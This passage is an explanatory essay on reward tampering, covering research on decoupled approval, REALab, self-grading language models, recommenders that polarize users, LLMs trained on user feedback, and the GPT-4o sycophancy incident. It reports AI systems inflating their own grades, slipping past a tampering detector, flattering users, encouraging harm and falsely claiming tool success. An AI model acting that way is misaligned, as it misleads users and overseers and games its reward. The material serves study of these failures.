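An agent with a short horizon still has a motive to tamper if tampering raises its reward immediately. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by separating the action the agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one and asks an overseer about the other, called the *query*. It then becomes more or less likely to choose the query action in future, depending on the overseer's approval.

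Suppose the overseer gives repairs a 7 and altering the records a 6, and altering the records adds 4 to any approval that the city stores that day. An agent that receives feedback on its own action sees a 7 after repairs and a 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose that the agent draws the action and the query separately, and that it tampers with probability q. The average approval it sees is

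for repairs: 7 + 4q
for tampering: 6 + 4q.

Repairs stay one point ahead however often the agent tampers, because the false points that enter the record raise the approval for both plans equally.

Uesato and colleagues prove this for a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to the feedback on it. Let π(k) be the probability that the policy gives to query k, δ(k) the overseer's true approval, and c the corruption that the agent's action causes. The expected adjustment is

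E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)].

Here ∇ is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. The second term separates into a product because c does not depend on the query. This product is zero because the probabilities must add up to one, so an equal push on every query cancels out on average. The expected adjustment is therefore the same as without tampering.

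This proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount whatever the query is, which may not be true of real tampering. If forging replaced every stored approval with a 10, repairs would average 7(1 − q) + 10q and tampering 6(1 − q) + 10q. The advantage of repairs would shrink to 1 − q and disappear only if the agent always tampered.

An action that raises approval only for itself, which Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandizing*, is harder to handle. Suppose the system sends the overseer a letter arguing for more letters, which adds 4 points when the query concerns letters and none when it concerns repairs. If a fraction q of queries concern letters, letters average 6 + 4q and repairs stay at 7, so the system learns to send letters once q exceeds 0.25. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can tolerate such actions if the agent chooses them rarely enough at first, but they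 leave the proof to later work.

Two actions drawn separately can still be correlated over a whole training run. When the policy favors tampering, the agent is more likely both to tamper and to ask about tampering, so inflated approval tends to coincide with questions about tampering. In a two-action test of Q-learning, Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by making larger adjustments for queries that the agent seldom asks. The agent favored the right action at least four-fifths of the time in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, compared with 15 of 100 without it.

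### What happened in REALab

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world in which an agent can physically interfere with its own feedback. The agent walks around a three-dimensional room collecting apples. The simulator stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks in the same room, so the agent changes the value it receives if it pushes a block.

Kumar and colleagues use moved blocks to represent real corruption of people's answers. In one of their examples, a personal assistant that learns from a user's satisfaction ratings encourages an addictive game because the game makes the user easier to satisfy. In another, an AI economist influences survey methods until reported unemployment falls while actual unemployment stays the same. Kumar and colleagues also count lasting changes to a person's preferences as corruption, and their true standard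 is what the user would have wanted before any manipulation.

Uesato and colleagues trained several agents on a task in which small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
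| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval methods in the table use policy gradients. Approval without decoupling prevented most tampering, because these agents looked only one step ahead. They collected apples as intended but also picked up blocks they came across. Decoupling lowered the tampering rate to that of an agent that could gain nothing by moving the blocks and sometimes knocked them by accident. The agent trained against the detector learned to shift each block a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector.

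The conditions in these experiments favored decoupling, because the approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards. Its approval was accurate for the task, but it could not recognize tampering. In another task, where the approving network was trained to avoid tampering, policy-gradient agents tampered in 1 percent of episodes with or without decoupling. Decoupling therefore matters most when the overseer cannot recognize tampering.

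Wellbeing reports do not fit this method directly, because a resident can report how her life has gone but not how it would have gone under a different plan. The city would need an overseer to read a proposed plan and predict how much it would help. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that such approval may be harder to give, since the overseer has to imagine situations that never occurred.

### An overseer who trusts the survey

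All three designs need an overseer to estimate how a plan affects people's lives. Suppose the overseer has only the wellbeing reports to go on, and the letters praising how well residents cope raised the average answer in a trial district from 6 to 10 without improving lives. An overseer who takes the reports at face value will conclude that the letters improve lives by four points.

| Design | Improving lives | Letters, if the overseer knows that lives stayed the same | Letters, if the overseer trusts the survey |
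|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Short horizon with approval | 11 | 10 | 30 |
| Decoupled approval (before any corruption) | 7 | 6 | 10 |

The letters score 10 under the path-specific objective because, in the designers' model, the rise comes from W, which the objective counts in full. With a short horizon, the overseer expects the four extra points to last for five more years and adds 20 to this year's 10. Decoupling also fails, because it removes only the errors that tampering adds to an overseer's judgement. Here the overseer's own judgement is wrong, and the overseer prefers letters to repairs whichever plan the system carries out.

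With a short horizon, the system's incentive to tamper also depends on which survey the overseer reads. If the overseer waits for next year's answers before approving this year's plan, the system has a reason to influence those answers, and tampering in several steps is rewarded again. Relying on last year's answers removes that reason, because this year's plan cannot change them, but the overseer may then approve the wrong plans.

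This conflicts with the proposal by Anderson and colleagues to train chatbots on later follow-ups, which is meant to stop models from learning to please users instead of helping them. *MONA* cannot fix that problem, because a flattering reply can win immediate approval in one step. The paper discusses a rival method that shows raters simulated consequences before they judge a reply. It argues that for future superhuman systems, it will be safer to judge replies without seeing outcomes and to address flattery by other means.

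A provider could use follow-ups without scoring the model on its own users' answers. Raters could study what happened to people advised by human counselors, then judge the model's replies before anyone knew how its users fared. The model could not have influenced those people's answers, but the raters would have little evidence for judging advice that no counselor had tried.

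## What trained systems do when rewarded on people's ratings

The designs so far describe what an agent would choose once it knows which plan brings the most reward. In practice, developers usually train AI systems by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a reward and becomes more or less likely to repeat it. An incentive to alter reports has no effect on such a system until the system happens to alter a report during training.

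Suppose the city trains its support system this way, and the system initially alters the reports in one decision out of 10,000 and improves lives in the rest. At that rate, it has about a one in ten chance of altering the reports at least once in 1,000 decisions, and is almost certain to do so in 100,000. Suppose each round of training then makes a plan more common in proportion to its reward, which is 10 for altering the reports and 7 for improving lives. The odds of altering the reports grow by a factor of 10/7 per round, so after 26 rounds the system alters them more often than not, even if it has no concept of reward.

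Systems learn some kinds of tampering much sooner than others during training. A system that has never opened the survey database cannot earn reward by editing it. But if it writes letters every day, some will be slightly more flattering than others, and training can gradually increase the flattery.

### Pursuing reward and being shaped by it

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that trained agents do not generally pursue reward, an objection that Cohen and colleagues faced. In his view, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. Suppose the city's system, after years of earning reward by repairing flats, discovers that it could edit the survey file. It may correctly predict that editing the file would bring reward, and that this reward would make it edit more and repair less in future. If it had come to care about repaired flats, it would then have a reason to leave the file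 alone.

Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. Training selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the system has earned reward only in years when it repaired flats, training selects equally for a system that pursues reward and one that pursues repaired flats. Cohen and colleagues start from a similar ambiguity but reach the opposite conclusion, because they expect an advanced agent to test both explanations of its reward.

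One reply is that the objection covers too few systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern's view that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. Turner's original argument concerned methods that adjust an agent's behavior directly, without a model of the world. In the four-project case, the city's system predicts each plan's score and picks the plan with the highest one, so the argument does not apply to it.

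Another reply is that language models are trained on text about reward, and about machines that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now accepts this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

A system that plans to raise ratings and one that flatters from reinforced habit may send residents identical letters. The city could try to tell which it has by saying that this year's survey will not affect the system's reward. If the system believed this, a planner would have no reason to keep flattering residents, but a system acting from habit would probably continue. The difference matters when the city blocks one form of tampering, because a planner can immediately look for another, while a system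 acting from habit would need more training to find one.

### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied a case in which the model can tamper at every step because it answers a question and then grades its own answer from 0 to 1. *Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.

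The experiment used two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, trained under three conditions. In the control condition, the model did not grade itself, and an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model graded itself, but the outside measure still set the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was its reward. The last two conditions used the same grading prompt, so a difference between them shows the effect of using the model's own grade as its reward.

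The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarized news articles in one sentence. For the summaries, the outside measure was how closely the wording matched a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds.

On summaries, the Llama model that set its own reward soon gave itself grades of about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting measure *grade inflation* by subtracting average accuracy from the average grade. For summaries, this was about 0.92 when grades set the reward and about 0.55 when they did not. So the models were overconfident even without an incentive, and the incentive added about 0.37. Some of that increase may come from worse summaries rather than higher grades.

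Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20 when grades set the reward. Africa and Ting suggest that models start inflating their grades sooner when a task is ambiguous, because honest work is then less certain to be rewarded. If they are right, wellbeing is a bad subject for self-grading, since even careful people disagree about what a good life is. Mistral got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a system can learn to do a task and to exaggerate its success at the same time.

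Their mathematical argument shows why a shorter planning horizon would not help here. Let the highest possible reward be 1 per step and the expected reward for honest work be at most r, which is below 1. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values reward one step later. An agent that always gives itself the top grade earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

If the agent works honestly once and then does whatever brings the most reward, it earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Inflating the grade earns at least 1 − r more than that for every value of γ. With r = 0.7, the equivalent of the city's 7, the difference is at least 0.3, even if γ is 0 and the agent counts only immediate reward.

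The experiment shows the reporting route in its simplest form, much like forging stored answers, and it measures the quality of the work independently of the grade. But no person stood between the model and the grade, and a high grade was always available and took no skill to produce. The results therefore do not indicate how easily a system could learn to change what residents write. Africa and Ting also warn that a larger model that understood its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether its developers release it, even if the grades did not affect its reward.

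### Recommendations that change the user

A system can also raise its ratings by changing the people who give them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) studies a service that recommends news articles and earns a reward for each click. The paper's causal diagram separates the user's recorded clicks from the hidden opinions behind them. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on three articles about student politics, Alice because she follows politics and Bob because his friends were in the photographs. The service has the same record for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

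As in the recommender example from *Agent Incentives*, recommendations can also change what users think. The path

recommendation → opinions → clicks → reward

therefore gives the service a possible reason to influence opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans call *user tampering* "learnable" if changing a user's opinions would raise the expected reward. A service "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it in a world where recommendations could not change opinions. This definition does not depend on whether the service plans to influence anyone, so it avoids the dispute about what trained agents pursue.

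Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulation to test whether a learning algorithm would exploit user tampering. A simulated service makes 30 recommendations to a user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. The five simulated users range from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The strongly left-wing user, for example, initially clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of the others. Showing left- or right-wing users an article from the opposing side makes them, on average, more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent. The researchers based this effect on studies in which exposure to opposing views made some social media users more polarized.

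Suppose each opposing article raises that chance by a fifth. If the service shows the strongly left-wing user 30 left-wing articles, it gets 12 clicks on average. If it starts with four right-wing articles, those get only 0.4 clicks on average, but the user then clicks on 75 percent of the 26 left-wing articles that follow, which brings the expected total to 19.9 clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the service with a simple version of Q-learning that provably approaches the best policy, and tested it in 10,000 simulated sessions with each user. The service followed the same pattern with both left-wing users. In roughly the first quarter of a session, it mostly recommended centrist and left-wing articles to learn the user's preferences. In the second quarter, it recommended mainly right-wing articles, although these earned few clicks at the time. By the second half, the user had become more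 left-wing, and the service recommended mainly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it used the same strategies on new users with different starting preferences. The service could not polarize the centrist user in this simulation, and it followed that user's preferences.

A much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the session, then recommended only the one with the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the tampering policy when less manipulative ones did about as well. But the crude policy also polarized people by accident, because about three of its ten random recommendations to a left- or right-wing user would come from the opposing side.

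In the city example, clicks correspond to survey answers, and users' opinions are part of the reporting process unless the designers count them as part of welfare. The simulation does not measure how well anyone's life is going, and the researchers built the polarizing effect into it. The result therefore shows that a learning algorithm can find and use such an effect when one exists, but not whether a support service could change how residents answer a survey.

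### Why known remedies do not carry over

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering differs from reward-function tampering because the rule that turns clicks into reward stays the same. The system instead changes how the user, who is part of its environment, responds to it. The usual remedies assume an intended rule that the system's actions cannot alter, but there is no such fixed version of a user's opinions.

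According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, TI-considering agents, direct learning and counterfactual agents all fail as remedies because they require that the hidden facts about what people want have no causal influence on the next state of the world. A recommender needs that influence, because it can learn from clicks only if people's opinions affect them. The city's survey likewise depends on the reporting process influencing the answers.

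TI-ignoring agents are more promising. The designers could model a user's opinions at the start and reward the service for the clicks it would get from someone who still held them. The service would then earn no reward for polarizing the user. But if she later became interested in politics for her own reasons, the service would keep recommending too little political content. To correct this, the designers would have to distinguish natural changes in her opinions from changes the service caused. The city would have the same problem if it froze today's reporting process.

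Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining several models, each representing the interests of a different group, such as writers, readers or society at large. Every model except the readers' would plan ahead. The readers' model could still favor content that pleases readers, but it would have no incentive to change their opinions to get more clicks later. A system rewarded on reported wellbeing and built this way could still use flattery that raises the reports immediately.

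### Language models trained on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested systems in conversations of only one or two exchanges, which left almost no room for long-term planning. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. They trained the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

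| Setting | What the model learned to do | Why ratings rose |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | encourage it | the user wanted approval |
| Booking: the booking tool fails where the user cannot see it | claim success, or talk the user out of the trip | the user did not learn of the failure |
| Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful | leave out the risks | the user tried it and enjoyed it at first |
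| Politics: a user asks about a divisive issue | agree, even with extreme views | the user wanted agreement |

In three of these settings, the model raised its ratings mainly by altering what users reported. The booking assistant's false claims are an example of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. In the therapy setting, the model raised its ratings while encouraging users to harm themselves, which resembles the threats about the repair queue. The advice setting is less clear, because a hedonist would count the user's initial enjoyment as an improvement in welfare, though perhaps a brief one.

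These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model rarely did anything harmful and the method explored only by random sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest that the method was good at detecting subtle changes in harmless replies that could raise ratings, so training did not depend on first sampling a rare, extreme reply. Gemma-2 language models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

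Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. Even when only 2 percent did, the model learned to recognize these users from their background information and encouraged their drug use, while giving the others appropriate advice.

This would be hard for a provider to notice. A random sample of 100 conversations has a 13 percent chance of including none of those users. A provider would also learn little from the average rating. If the city's system raised the answers of 2 percent of residents by four points each, the average would rise by 0.08 points, about as much as Deaton found that the recession lowered it.

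Neither of the main remedies tested was reliable. Adding examples from standard safety training barely reduced harmful behavior in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve the model's results on tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking.

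Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes while openly considering how to manipulate the user. This reasoning may not show a plan to raise ratings, because the training had not used written reasoning, and the researchers caution that a model's reasoning may not reflect what produced its reply. They interpret the behavior as a kind of motivated reasoning, in which the model found excuses for what training had rewarded. They also mention an experiment in which other researchers tried to lead models step by step from flattery to tampering with their reward, and the models tampered only in very rare cases.

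The study involved no real users, so it did not measure anyone's wellbeing. One language model judged how harmful the replies were, and another produced the ratings by predicting what people would like. The study therefore cannot establish how many people would reward harmful advice, or whether they would still approve of it when surveyed weeks later. Williams and colleagues argue that even a small minority of users who reward such advice would be enough to create the problem.

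### OpenAI's thumbs-up signal

Within six months, OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, the model that millions of people then used through ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after an update on 25 April 2025 the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

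Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The changes weakened the main reward signal's influence. Suppose that signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply two points ahead. If the ratings have weight λ and the main signal has weight 1 − λ, the flattering reply gets the higher combined reward when 2λ > 1 − λ, or λ > 1/3. Training could therefore produce a flattering model even if the main signal still favors honest replies.

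OpenAI's tests before the release did not stop the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the incident, reports that some testers found the model slightly "off". But OpenAI also compared the reactions of users who were given the update with those of users who had the old version, and it went ahead after the results were favorable. The comparison was a weak check because it relied on users' immediate approval, which was also part of the reward. In the city, this would be like checking a suspicious survey by surveying the same residents again.

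OpenAI said in its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces on the company's community forum, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its own *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would change its training methods and its standing instructions to the model to discourage flattery. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, thought the problem might be more fundamental. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes his view that any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

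The incident involved real people and a commercial product, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the new reward. People rated single replies, and the company's explanation is based on what the model said to them, not on how their lives went afterwards. The incident shows that rewarding immediate approval can reward flattery, but it does not show that asking people about their lives later would have the same effect.

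### High ratings for conversations that may do harm

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for potential harm in real conversations and compared it with people's ratings. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations without reading individual conversations themselves. A conversation had *disempowerment potential* if it could lead someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that went against their values. In one pattern, the AI wrote complete romantic messages, which the user apparently sent word for word.

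The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues also studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds than to the average conversation.

Ratings differed more when there were signs that the harm had already happened. They were still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their values or accepted judgements that were not their own. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to regret. Some people who had sent messages drafted by the model later said the words did not sound like them, whereas most people who had adopted a false belief kept believing it.

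The follow-up questions that Anderson and colleagues propose can correct for regret, but only if people discover that something went wrong. Suppose honest advice gets a 7 now and an 8 in the follow-up. A message the user soon regrets gets a 9 now and a 4 later, while a comforting falsehood the user never detects gets a 9 both times. Replacing the first rating with the follow-up puts the honest advice ahead of the regretted message, but the falsehood still ranks highest.

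These comparisons do not show that disempowering replies cause high ratings. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, possibly because more capable models gave people fewer ordinary failures to complain about. In that case, the share could have risen among rated conversations without rising among all conversations. The researchers also had no record of users' lives beyond what users mentioned in the same conversation.

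Companies often train on the scores of a reward model, also called a *preference model*, instead of on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring reply from groups of increasing size. Selecting from larger groups did not change the share of disempowering replies much, so the preference model did not correct the problem, though raw ratings might have made it worse.

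Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) review research on long-term AI use in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* and cite emerging evidence that flattering answers can make people feel less responsible for a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. The person who receives such an answer may feel better and say so, both immediately and in a later survey. A survey of the chatbot's users would miss the effect on the other person in the conflict, unless that person also used the chatbot.
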